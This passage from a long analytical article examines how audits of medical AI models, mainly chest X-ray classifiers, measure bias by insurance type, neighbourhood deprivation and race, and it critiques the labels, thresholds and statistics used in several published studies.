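A harder problem arises if doctors had already overlooked disease in some groups. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the training and test images came from the same records, so any such mistakes are in both. If radiologists missed disease in 20 of 100 sick Medicaid patients, the records would list those 20 as healthy. A model that copies the radiologists would clear the same 20 people, and the audit would count that as 20 correct answers. If a fairer model flagged them, the audit would penalise it for 20 false alarms.

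This is a strong reason to distrust the labels, but it does not explain the reported gaps very well. A fair model tested on such labels would appear to overdiagnose the neglected group, but the under-served groups in the study mostly had less overdiagnosis. If doctors overlooked more disease in Medicaid patients and the model learned to do the same, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Ordinary labelling mistakes could create a gap, though. Software had produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and when CheXpert's developers compared it with radiologists, its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. If the software wrongly marked 5% of healthy X-rays as diseased in every group, a group of 1,000 with 200 healthy people would have 810 X-rays labelled diseased, of which 10 were really healthy. A group of 1,000 with 500 healthy people would have 525 labelled diseased, of which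 25 were really healthy. A perfect model would call the mislabelled X-rays healthy, so it would appear to miss disease in 1.2% of the X-rays labelled diseased in the first group and 4.8% in the second. Better labels seem to help. When researchers switched to labels that a large language model had extracted from the reports, the gaps between demographic groups shrank in all the networks they tried.

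Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They warned in their paper that the labelling software could be a large source of bias and that the labels may contain doctors' own biases. They also argued that a sick patient whom the model clears is harmed even if the model does so because disease is rarer in that patient's group. According to Lee (2022) in *Diagnosis*, a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, their published reply accepted several of the points about disease rates, biased training data and automatic labels, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must deal with before hospitals use such models. The journal that published the reply also published *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), a separate comment on confounding, where a third factor such as age accounts for an apparent link.

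If the labels are good enough, a hospital can take the gap into account when deciding whether to use the model, even without knowing the cause. A developer needs to know the cause to fix the gap. Bernhardt and colleagues note that reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds can correct for different disease rates, but that if diagnoses in the records are wrong, someone has to relabel the images. The 2021 paper lists drawbacks of using separate thresholds: the hospital must know each patient's group, the number of thresholds multiplies as attributes are combined, and fewer missed cases in a group usually mean more false alarms.

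The critique does not report disease rates by insurance type. Whether the threshold explanation accounts for the Medicaid gap depends on how often Medicaid patients' X-rays are clear and how much younger those patients are than the "other" group. Comparing patients within narrow age bands, using labels from radiologists who reread the images, would do much to settle the question.

### Later audits

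Most later audits of X-ray models have kept the 2021 definition of underdiagnosis. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,304,022 chest X-rays to apply it to three foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* applied it to MIMIC-CXR by sex, age and race. The underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. When rates differ this much by age, even a modest age difference between two insurance groups could produce a noticeable gap in their underdiagnosis rates.

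Fewer studies have re-examined insurance. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) cites *Underdiagnosis bias mitigation with expert foundation model's representation* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that X-ray models underdiagnose low-income patients with public insurance. As its title indicates, the Bahre paper also tests a remedy that uses features learned by a specialist foundation model. Seyyed-Kalantari co-wrote both papers, so neither independently replicates the 2021 result.

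A separate team, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), examined the effect of thresholds in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* They trained models to recognise 40 findings in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, 13 of them rare, and tested them on 78,946 images. With the usual thresholds, their main model missed 86.6% of the rare findings overall and 90.2% in the insurance group where it did worst. They then lowered the thresholds for rare findings without changing the model, choosing the thresholds that most helped the worst-off group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct.

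| | Usual thresholds | Lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Rare findings missed, all patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Missed in the worst-off insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| Difference | 3.6 points | 7.8 points |
| Alerts for rare findings per 100 X-rays | 6.4 | 19.3 |

Every group gained, but the worst-off insurance group ended up further behind the average. Lower thresholds also tripled the number of alerts, most of them false. The threshold strongly affects who is missed, as Bernhardt and colleagues said, but lowering it did not remove the difference between insurance groups here. Pham and colleagues do not say which insurance group was the worst off, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about Medicaid.

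Outside radiology, a study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, examined models that analyze images of tissue samples (reported in Imaging Technology News, 2024). The models' performance varied substantially by race, insurance type and age, and the researchers found that foundation models may reduce the differences.

### Knee pain, income and education

Heming and colleagues cite a study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) as a rare case where researchers had data on patients' own income and education. The study used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research cohort of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues investigated why poorer, less educated and Black patients report more pain than others whose knees look equally damaged on an X-ray. Stress or other factors outside the knee might explain the difference, or the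 standard way of grading X-rays might miss damage that causes pain.

Radiologists usually grade knees on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago from white British patients. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people. They measured how much of the pain gap between two groups disappeared when they compared knees of equal severity, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

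| Comparison | Pain gap, in points | Share explained by the standard grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $50,000 and higher incomes | 4.2 | 16% (5 to 29) | 32% (18 to 50) |
| No college degree and a degree | 5.3 | 8% (−1 to 18) | 30% (18 to 44) |
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% (3 to 16) | 43% (33 to 56) |

The network accounted for twice as much of the income gap in knee pain as the standard grade did, and nearly four times as much of the education gap. Some sources of knee pain in poorer patients are therefore visible on an X-ray but missing from the grade. This may affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get knee surgery. Lower-income patients in the cohort had 0.63 times the odds of surgery that other patients had, although the researchers could not observe how surgeons made their decisions.

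About two-thirds of the income and education gaps remained unexplained. The network was a weak predictor of any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the standard grade. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee it was using. According to *Why Does Knee Pain Differ by Education?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, differences in body weight and in the physical demands of jobs can each explain about a third of the education gap. These shares can overlap with the 30% explained by the network, since years of kneeling at work may cause damage that shows on an X-ray.

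The team also tested whether the network's performance depended on having disadvantaged patients in the training data. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, while networks trained on mixed sets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much. Removing all the lower-income patients or all the less educated patients had similar effects.

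The study is closer to an audit of the radiologists' grade than to a usual fairness audit, because it did not compare a model's error rates across groups. It also avoids the labelling problem that Bernhardt and colleagues describe. If a grade does not capture damage in poor patients, a model tested against that grade will look accurate for them. Patients' reports of pain are a check independent of the grade, though people may describe the same pain differently.

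This work would have been difficult to do with a hospital's archive. Participants in the cohort had agreed to take part in research, so the organisers could ask them all about income, education and pain in the same way, and radiologists scored their X-rays on a fixed scheme. However, the test group had only about 500 people with low incomes, so the confidence intervals are wide. Volunteers may also differ from ordinary patients, and the single income cut-off of $50,000 puts a student living alone in the same group as a family of five.

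### How well insurance type measures poverty

Hospitals without a research cohort will usually have to use insurance type. Unlike a neighbourhood measure, it describes the individual patient and needs no geocoding. Insurance can also affect care directly. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that patients in the same hospital receive care of different quality depending on their insurance. However, insurance type misclassifies many people when used as a measure of poverty.

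| Recorded type | What it mainly indicates | People it can mislead about |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | low income, in a state where the person qualifies | people who enrolled because of a disability or nursing-home costs |
| Medicare, 65 and over | age | poor and rich pensioners alike |
| Medicare, under 65 | long-term disability | disabled people with savings or a well-paid partner |
| Private | a job with health benefits, often the partner's or a parent's | low-paid workers |
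| Self-pay | no insurance | wealthy visitors from abroad |

Medicaid eligibility varies by state. Most states, including Massachusetts, cover adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty line. In Texas, an adult under 65 without children or a disability generally cannot get Medicaid, however poor. An audit that pools hospitals from both states would therefore group the same poor adult with Medicaid patients in Boston but with self-pay patients in Dallas.

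Many older people on low incomes have both Medicare and Medicaid. Because Medicare normally pays first, a record with room for only one insurer may list them under Medicare, just as it would wealthier patients of the same age.

Patients' insurance can also change over time. Chen and colleagues found that about 8% of patients in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database behind MIMIC-CXR, had more than one type, and they assigned each of them the type that suggested the lowest income. They consider the effect small. But the database shows a change only if the patient was admitted to the same hospital both before and after it, so the true share must be higher. Illness can also cause the change. Hospitals often help uninsured inpatients enrol in Medicaid, so some people are in the Medicaid group because they were sick enough to be admitted.

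Insurance is also related to race. Chen and colleagues trained their models on normal X-rays from patients under 65. In the MIMIC data, privately insured patients accounted for 43.5% of these images from white patients and 27.1% of those from Black patients. An audit by insurance alone will therefore reflect part of any gap by race.

Even so, insurance may predict income better than an address does. Suppose, using invented figures, that 85% of Medicaid patients and 35% of privately insured patients have household incomes at or below the US median. If only income affected the model's errors, a true gap of 10 points between low-income and higher-income patients would appear as a 5-point gap between Medicaid and privately insured patients, compared with 2.4 points for census tracts. If insurance also affects which scanner patients get or how late they arrive, the gap by insurance could be larger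 than the gap by income.

An auditor can avoid the worst confusion by comparing Medicaid, private and uninsured patients under 65 within the same age bands, keeping disabled people on Medicare separate and using each patient's insurance status on the day of the scan. CheXpert Plus does not fully allow this because its only insurance categories are Medicaid, Medicare and private, with none for uninsured patients.

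Outside the United States, insurance type is often a poor indicator of income. Pham and colleagues also audited a Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays that has no insurance or race data, and they chose not to apply American categories to it. Where everyone has the same public cover, an auditor needs another measure, such as education or receipt of a means-tested benefit like the free supplementary health cover in the French study by Bryere and colleagues.

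## Audits that add neighbourhood data to race, sex and age

A hospital database that lacks patients' incomes can still include data about their neighbourhoods. Yang and colleagues added such data to MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that supplies the insurance data for MIMIC-CXR, and three later audits reuse their work. All four audits compare a model's errors between areas, but none recalculates the gap between Black and white patients after adjusting for area. That adjustment is difficult because it can either show how disadvantage reaches patients or make the disadvantage seem to disappear.

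### The Boston linkage

The team started from patients' ZIP codes, which the public version of MIMIC-IV leaves out, and kept only those in Massachusetts. It estimated each patient's county from a Department of Housing and Urban Development table that lists the share of each ZIP code's home addresses in each county, treating that share as the probability that the patient lived there. It then added figures from three public sources, using the year closest to each admission.

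| Source | Measures attached |
|---|---|
| County Health Rankings, a yearly comparison of counties within each state | 163 |
| Social Vulnerability Index and its inputs | 160 |
| Social determinants database of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | 1,327 |

The team says it used counties to protect privacy, but a few of these exact figures are enough to identify a county. According to Brown University's *MIMIC IV* documentation page, the MIMIC datasets meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard. That standard does not allow the data to include counties, so the team could publish the linked file only under another HIPAA provision.

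The study covered 42,665 adults in intensive care who stayed in hospital for at least three days. The team trained three common types of model, with and without the social measures, to predict death in hospital, death within a year and unplanned readmission within 30 days.

The social measures did not make the predictions more accurate. The table gives the AUC for readmission, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second column gives the results of a check on 13,324 patients in the All of Us programme, from more than 35 hospitals.

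| Information given to the model | Boston | All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| Social measures only | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Medical record without notes | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The All of Us check covered far more of the country, but it used only seven social measures, and these described three-digit ZIP areas, which are larger than most counties. More detailed data might still help.

Other hospital studies have had mixed results. In *Influence of social deprivation index on in-hospital outcomes of COVID-19*, a neighbourhood index added nothing to predictions of death among more than 30,000 New York inpatients. *Comparison of predicting cardiovascular disease hospitalization* cites a study in which social measures improved predictions of death from heart failure, but only for Black patients. One likely reason for the weak results is that laboratory tests and vital signs already reflect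 much of the harm poverty has done by the time a patient is admitted.

Adding the Social Vulnerability Index to the full medical record lowered the false positive rate for readmission from 35% to 27%. But the share of readmitted patients whom the model correctly flagged also fell, from 65% to 57%. About 6% of patients were readmitted, so for every 1,000 patients, adding the index led to about 75 fewer false positives and about 5 more missed readmissions.

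| | Without the index | With the index |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted patients flagged, out of 60 | 39 | 34 |
| Other patients flagged, out of 940 | 329 | 254 |

Raising the original model's threshold would have had a similar effect, because a higher threshold also reduces both kinds of flag. The AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, so the index barely helped the model tell the two groups apart.

According to the paper's abstract, social measures can make models fairer for some groups. In the five groups of patients with diabetes that were tested, such as Black patients and those over 75, adding social measures significantly improved calibration, the false positive rate or recall 19 times and significantly worsened one of them 14 times. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because well over a hundred comparisons were made at the 5% significance level. The results support the claim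 only weakly, since there were nearly as many losses as gains.

Adding neighbourhood data did not improve the predictions, but the data can still be useful for dividing patients into groups for the audit.

### Where the false alarms fell

In the audit of the readmission model, older patients, Black patients and female patients had higher false positive rates than others. So did patients from areas with low median incomes, many public transport commuters or many adults who had not finished high school. The paper charts these rates without giving exact values and examines one attribute at a time.

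The areas in this audit may not have been counties. Both versions of the paper call them counties, but the published cut-offs for the income quartiles run from $10,446 to $250,001, and those for public transport run from zero to 77.6% of workers. No Massachusetts county comes near those extremes, though such values do occur in census tracts. The Census Bureau uses $250,001 as a code for any median above $250,000. A table in the first preprint by Yang and colleagues also lists tracts, not counties, for two of the three sources.

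If the audit used census tracts, many patients may have been assigned to the wrong one. A ZIP code usually lies within one county but often covers several tracts. If a ZIP code is spread evenly over eight tracts and the software picks one at random, the patient has a one in eight chance of being assigned to the right one.

If the audit used counties, its three area-level findings, on income, transport and schooling, may all reflect the same difference between Boston and its suburbs. Suffolk County, which contains Boston, has by far the most public transport commuters in the state and a lower median income than the suburban counties around it.

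City and suburban patients differ in other ways that affect a readmission model. A single-hospital database records a readmission only if the patient returns to that hospital, and patients who live far away may go to a nearer one. *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index*, a study of readmissions in Maryland, warns of a similar problem with patients who cross the state line. It adds that county figures may miss the neighbourhood differences that matter most for readmission.

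The threshold is another possible cause. The readmission model's calibration error was 0.39 before the team added social measures. With a readmission rate of 6%, this suggests that the average predicted risk was around 45%. The 50% threshold was therefore close to the middle of the scores, where a small difference in average risk between two groups can move many people above or below it. If patients from poorer areas really are readmitted more often, a single threshold will also raise more false alarms among patients from those areas who are not readmitted.

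The audit found only that, at this threshold, the model raised more false alarms for patients assigned to some parts of Massachusetts than for those assigned to others. This difference is a good reason to collect patients' own incomes and check again, but it is not evidence that the model performs differently for poor patients than for their better-off neighbours.

### Three audits that reuse the linkage

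Dana, Lama and Mira Moukheiber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) co-wrote all three later audits. *Looking Beyond What You See* (Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues, 2023) studied chest X-rays. *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients* (Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2025) studied patients on ventilators. *EchoQA* (Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on reports of heart ultrasound scans. All three papers used the same linked data as Yang and colleagues but described the areas differently.

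| Audit | Area level stated in the paper |
|---|---|
| Readmission and death (Yang) | county in the text; tract for two sources in a table of the first preprint |
| Chest X-rays | tract for income, county for insurance |
| Ventilation | tract |
| Heart ultrasound reports | tract |

The chest X-ray team divided patients into eight groups by race (white or non-white), income and insurance. It measured income as the median household income of the patient's census tract, and insurance as the share of people under 65 in the patient's county who were uninsured. Massachusetts has one of the lowest uninsured rates in the country, so its "high" and "low" counties differ by only a few percentage points. MIMIC-IV included each patient's own insurance type, but the team preferred area data.

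To reduce gaps between groups, the researchers retrained the last layer of a neural network on equal numbers of images from each group, with a penalty for unequal errors. The main fairness score, which is the gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged over 14 labels, fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Accuracy, weighted to allow for rare findings, fell from 64% to 60%. The paper does not report results for each group, so readers cannot tell whether poor Black patients, for example, fared worst.

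Comparing the best and worst of eight groups also exaggerates unfairness when the groups are small. The test set had 2,500 images, or about 310 per group if evenly divided, and some findings are rare. Suppose each group has ten images with a given finding, and a fair model has the same 60% chance of detecting it in each image. The detection rates of the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 44 percentage points by chance alone, so a starting score of 0.42 could be mostly noise.

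One model used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict which patients would need a ventilator for more than 14 days. Another used five days of data to predict which patients could come off the ventilator and stay off for at least a week. For each of eight area measures, researchers split patients into two halves and compared the share of true cases that each model caught in each half.

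The models for both tasks did better for patients from areas with high employment. But on five of the eight measures, the favoured half changed from one task to the other. For example, the first model did better in areas where many people relied on public assistance, and the second did better where few did. A model can favour different groups on different tasks, but chance could also produce a similar pattern.

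The published uncertainty estimates do not resolve this. For the 14-day prediction, the paper reports an AUC of 0.778 with a 95% interval from 0.776 to 0.780, which is far too narrow for about 1,000 test patients. The team probably measured the precision of the average across its 1,000 bootstrap resamples instead of how much the resamples differed. The correct interval would be roughly 30 times as wide. If the error bars on the fairness gaps have the same fault, chance could account for many of the gaps.

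The language models answered questions about written heart ultrasound reports, such as how severe a valve problem was. Each report contained the answer. The team measured accuracy by the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (the F1 score). It then divided patients into four groups on each of six area measures, including unemployment and disability, and averaged the absolute differences between each group's score and the overall score.

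The most accurate model, Mistral-7B with extra training on such reports, had an overall F1 score of 0.98 and average differences between 0.003 and 0.006. This is reassuring, but a patient's address has few ways to affect the answer in this task because the doctor who wrote the report has already made the diagnosis. The audit cannot detect any bias in that diagnosis.

A small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly for every group. Meditron, a medical language model, had some of the smallest gaps in the study but an F1 score of 0.12.

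The very large gaps that the paper reports for three commercial models, including 0.84 for GPT-4o, must be errors. GPT-4o's overall score was also 0.84, and groups scoring between 0 and 1 could not average 0.84 while differing from it by 0.84 on average. The gaps for Claude and Cohere also nearly equal their overall scores, as they would if the software had subtracted zero instead of the overall score. The table therefore cannot show that the commercial models were less fair than the others.

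### A causal diagram of race and income

An auditor who finds a racial gap may want to know how much of it is due to income. A simple diagram shows two ways in which race could affect whether a model misses a patient's disease:

race → income → missed disease

race → missed disease

"Race" here means how other people and institutions classify and treat someone, not biology. In the upper line, discrimination in schools, hiring or housing lowers a person's income, and low income leads to late or poor care, which makes the disease harder for the model to detect. The lower line covers every route that does not pass through income, such as when a doctor takes a Black patient's symptoms less seriously and orders fewer tests.

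In the invented table below, both lines have an effect. Low-income people make up 70% of the sick Black patients and 30% of the sick white patients.

| Disease missed by the model | Low income | Higher income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 34% | 14% | 28% |
| White patients | 30% | 10% | 16% |

The overall gap between Black and white patients is 12 points, and this is the gap Black patients actually experience. Among patients with similar incomes it is 4 points, so income accounts for the other 8. If the diagram leaves out nothing important, 4 points is also an estimate of the gap that would remain if Black and white patients had the same incomes.

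Reporting only the adjusted figure can hide two-thirds of the harm. A hospital might say that its model has "only a small racial gap after accounting for income", as if low incomes were a natural fact about Black patients. Reporting both figures shows how much of the gap runs through income. It also helps in choosing a remedy, since better care for low-income patients could remove most of the gap here but not all of it.

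Adjusting for a neighbourhood's income, as most auditors would have to, can have the opposite effect and leave too much of the gap. Without the lower line, only a patient's own income matters, and the whole racial gap is 8 points. According to the census figures from Moss and colleagues, about 60% of low-income adults and 36% of others live in lower-income tracts. If those shares are the same for Black and white patients, comparing them within each kind of tract still gives a racial gap of about 7.6 points. The adjustment removes only about 0.4 points, although patients' own income explains the whole gap. An auditor could easily mistake the remaining 7.6 points for discrimination in the clinic or, worse, for a biological difference.

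The Boston data have this weakness. Yang and colleagues found only weak correlations between race and the area measures, so adjusting for those measures would probably not have changed the racial gap much. The chest X-ray study found a clearer pattern. By its counts, 71% of the images from non-white patients came from lower-income areas, compared with 39% of those from white patients. (The counts for its eight groups add up to 156,497 images, not the 193,730 that the paper gives as the total.)

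### When the racial difference reverses

The meta-analysis of prostate cancer by Vince and colleagues (2023) found that Black patients' death rate was higher than white patients' in studies that considered few social factors but lower in studies that considered more, a larger change than the diagram can explain.

If social disadvantage were the only reason for the higher death rate, fully accounting for it would eliminate the difference, not reverse it. Something else must have contributed to the reversal.

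Adjusting for income may have introduced a new distortion. Chronic illness raises the risk of death and can lower income by causing people to lose their jobs. Black men face more obstacles to a good income, so illness is less likely to be the reason for a low income among Black men than among white men. Suppose 40% of low-income white men and 20% of low-income Black men have a chronic illness, and that 10% of men with such an illness die, compared with 5% of the rest. The death rate among low-income men is then 7% for white men and 6% for Black men, but Black men appear to do better only because fewer of those with low incomes are ill.

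A meta-analysis of this kind compares studies of different patients, so the studies may also differ in ways other than the social data they use. Studies that adjust for many social factors may come from health systems with unusually good records and more equal care. A better test would use one group of patients and recalculate the racial difference after adding each social measure.

Yang and colleagues caution against reading the result as proof that there are no racial disparities, and conclude that health researchers should analyse race and social factors together. The same advice applies to AI audits, where a gap can shrink, persist or reverse after adjustment for reasons unrelated to how the model treats people.

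### Heart-risk equations without race

Doctors already use a risk calculator that replaced race with an optional neighbourhood score. In 2023 the American Heart Association released PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure over the next 10 or 30 years. The previous US equations, from 2013, had separate versions for Black and white people. PREVENT does not use race, but a doctor can enter the patient's ZIP code to include the area's score on the Social Deprivation Index.

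The change avoids treating race as a biological cause of heart disease. Two people with the same blood pressure, cholesterol and other results now get the same estimate whatever their race. The deprivation score can still raise the estimate for someone whose surroundings may be harming their health. Without the score, the estimate could be too low for patients in poor areas, and they could miss out on treatment.

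However, everyone in a ZIP code gets the same score, so the calculator raises the estimate for a well-paid lawyer in a deprived area but not for a cleaner in a rich one. Adding the index along with two laboratory tests also improved accuracy only slightly.

An audit still needs race data when the model it examines has dropped race as an input. PREVENT, for example, will underestimate the risk of a Black patient in a wealthy area if years of discrimination have raised her risk in ways that her ZIP code, blood pressure and other results do not capture. To detect this, auditors have to compare predicted and actual heart disease among Black patients in wealthy areas, which requires knowing who is Black.

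In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The software did not use race, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with similar needs.

### The case for measuring structural injustice

Some researchers think fairness research pays too much attention to race and sex, and not enough to the places and institutions that put people at a disadvantage. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should measure structural injustice, meaning social arrangements that reinforce and compound past injustice. They want these audits to come before any attempt to fix a model.

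Their definition of a social determinant is narrower than the usual medical one. It has to describe a shared setting, such as a neighbourhood or school district, so a person's own income does not count. It must also differ between places largely because of social forces such as public spending. A ZIP code fails this test because it is only a label, while school funding or air quality within it passes. Tang and colleagues point out that a government can improve a school's funding, unlike a ZIP code.

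An analysis of census data from California shows that race and sex alone hide large differences. Median annual income among African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. This is a good reason not to treat African American women as a single group. But the analysis measured deprivation with the Area Deprivation Index, which includes income, so part of the income gap follows from how the index is defined. The areas were also large, with at least 100,000 residents each. The analysis does not compare these women with white women in the same areas, so it does not show how much race still matters there.

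The second analysis used about 54,000 breast-screening records from OSF HealthCare, a US hospital group. On average, White women in the most deprived quarter of the index range had their first screening more than three years later than those in the least deprived quarter. Because the same screening guideline applied everywhere, the team sees the delay as consistent with obstacles such as poor transport or limited access to care. Part of the delay could also reflect gaps in the records, if more women in poorer areas had earlier mammograms at other hospitals.

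The team simulated 100,000 women in a rich region and 100,000 in a poor one, using national cancer rates, to estimate what earlier screening might achieve. It gave 10,000 screenings to the poor region and counted a success whenever a woman's first screening came no later than her cancer. Switching from the poor region's screening ages to the rich region's raised successes from 1,367 to 1,461, about 7%. Some gain was inevitable because the simulation favours earlier screening by design. The team says the simulation does not support causal claims.

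Its mathematical argument concerns college admissions. Reserving places for minority applicants can hold a non-minority applicant from a poor region to a higher standard than a minority applicant from a rich one. By analogy, a hospital that corrected its model only for race might not help poor white patients whose disease the model also misses.

The paper argues that social determinants are more than another attribute by which to divide people, because they describe conditions that someone could change, whereas race describes individuals. This difference is important for the remedy but matters little to the audit itself, because comparing error rates by neighbourhood deprivation takes the same arithmetic as comparing them by race. One of the paper's proposals, "Social Determinant Parity", is a comparison of this kind.

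### Why race has to stay in the audit

In their admissions model, Tang and colleagues assume that applicants' preparation does not depend on race once their region is known. They acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination within a region or a school. An audit that replaced race with neighbourhood data would rely on a similar assumption, which is often false in medicine.

A doctor can treat a Black patient and a white patient differently even when they live on the same street and earn the same salary, and a deprivation index would not record the difference. Some errors also come from equipment, such as fingertip pulse oximeters, which are more likely to overestimate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. The ventilation dataset includes pulse oximeter readings, so a model that uses those readings could underestimate how ill Black patients are in both rich and poor areas.

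Tang and colleagues also object to treating social determinants as steps on a path from race to an outcome, because a person's race does not cause the pollution or bus service in their area. They are right about the pollution itself, but race can affect who is exposed to it. Their paper describes how redlining, the past practice of marking Black districts as bad risks for mortgages, steered Black families into particular neighbourhoods. Living in a polluted area can therefore be one way racial discrimination harms an individual patient.

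An audit that keeps both kinds of attribute has to compare Black and white patients within income groups as well as overall, which takes a lot of data. In the invented table, 34% of low-income Black patients with disease are missed, compared with 30% of low-income white patients with disease. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference, an auditor would need about 2,100 sick low-income patients of each race. Combining the results across income groups would help, but only if the racial gap is similar in each.

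## Experiments on whether medical images reveal social circumstances

Public X-ray collections rarely record whether a patient is poor, but the images seem to contain faint signs of it. Since 2020, at least three teams have trained neural networks to predict a patient's insurance type from a chest X-ray alone, and all did better than chance. Nobody has established what these signs are. They matter to an audit because a network trained to find disease may also detect them, and because an auditor without insurance records may be tempted to use these predictions instead.

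### Early attempts and the problem of age

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to distinguish Medicaid patients from everyone else. It reached an AUC of 0.70, meaning that in 70 of 100 random pairs of one Medicaid patient and one other patient, it gave the Medicaid patient the higher score. Ranking patients by age alone also gave an AUC of 0.70. Because most people on Medicare are over 65, a network that recognises signs of old age in the skeleton can rule out Medicaid for many patients. Heat maps of the image areas that most affect a network's predictions highlighted bone edges and joints for both insurance and age.

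Adleberg and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 55,174 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. The networks predicted patients' insurance with an AUC of about 0.71 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.81) on new images from that collection. AuntMinnie's *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* reports an AUC of 0.675 for insurance at a separate group of urban hospitals, compared with 0.997 for sex, 0.892 for age and 0.832 for ethnicity.

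Chen and colleagues criticise the Adleberg study for including patients of all ages, which let the networks use age to identify Medicare patients. They also object that it kept X-rays showing chest disease, which may itself be related to insurance. Both criticisms are fair, and the Jabbour result shows how strong an effect age alone can have. The older MIMIC-IV labels were a further weakness because they did not separate private insurance from self-pay.

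### Normal X-rays from patients under 65

To avoid these problems, Chen and colleagues used only frontal X-rays that came from patients under 65, were labelled "no finding" and showed no medical devices. This left 41,571 images from MIMIC-CXR and 10,220 from CheXpert. They combined Medicaid and Medicare into a "public" group, compared it with private insurance and left out patients with other or no insurance. They trained three types of network on 80% of the images, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the rest, with no patient in more than one set.

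The best AUC was 0.70 for Boston and 0.68 for Stanford. When the team shuffled the insurance labels, the AUC fell to 0.51, close to chance. The first preprint, from November 2025, has slightly lower Boston figures but gives them for each network.

| Network | Boston | Stanford | Boston, white patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| SwinTransformer | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
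| MedMamba | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The last column shows a check on whether the networks could be relying on race, which is related to insurance. When the Boston data included only white patients, two of the three networks did as well as before. In a later version of the paper, the team repeated the check at Stanford and two networks did worse, which the researchers suspect was because they were poorly tuned. The Boston result is fairly good evidence that the networks there don't rely mainly on race.

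The evidence on age is weaker. The team also predicted insurance from age, sex and race without images, and the best of five standard methods reached only 0.59. But the team grouped age into three bands (under 40, 40 to 49 and 50 to 64) and race into white, Black and other. A network can estimate age from an X-ray much more precisely than those age bands do.

Exact age matters more because of how the team labelled insurance. It gave each Boston patient the lowest-income insurance type on their record, so a man who had an X-ray at 63 with private insurance and came back at 66 on Medicare would count as publicly insured. This is much less likely to happen to a man of 51, but the test without images put both men in the same age band.

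The problem is worse at Stanford, where the insurance records are years newer than the X-rays and many patients reached Medicare age in between. If the age limit was based on patients' age on the day of the X-ray, Medicare coverage was still linked to age, and much of the 0.68 could reflect age.

A rough estimate of how much this could matter assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the demographic clues are unrelated to the others. Removing demographic clues that alone give an AUC of 0.59 would then lower the Boston result only from 0.70 to 0.68. If exact ages and finer racial groups raised the demographic AUC to 0.65, the remaining clues would give about 0.64. Something besides demographics probably contributes, but it may be weaker than the 0.70 suggests.

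Chen and colleagues also tried to locate the clues in the image. They divided each Boston X-ray into a grid of nine patches and retrained MedMamba with one patch blacked out, then with only one patch visible.

| Version of the image | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One patch hidden | 0.633 (centre) | 0.657 (bottom middle) |
| Only one patch visible | 0.606 (bottom right) | 0.654 (top left) |

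With the whole image, the AUC was 0.667, so no single patch was essential and the top-left corner alone was almost as informative. The researchers conclude that the clues are spread across the image, with more in the upper two-thirds. The exact ranking of the patches is uncertain because the test set had about 4,200 images, which gives each AUC a margin of error of roughly 0.02, and more if many images came from the same patients.

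### What the networks may be detecting

Hardship may leave visible traces in the body. Heavy work, smoking, stress and poor food can affect bones, muscles and blood vessels, perhaps in ways that show on an X-ray a radiologist would call normal. Similarly, the network in the knee study by Pierson and colleagues detected sources of pain in poorer patients that the standard grade missed. Chen and colleagues consider bodily effects plausible but did not test for them directly.

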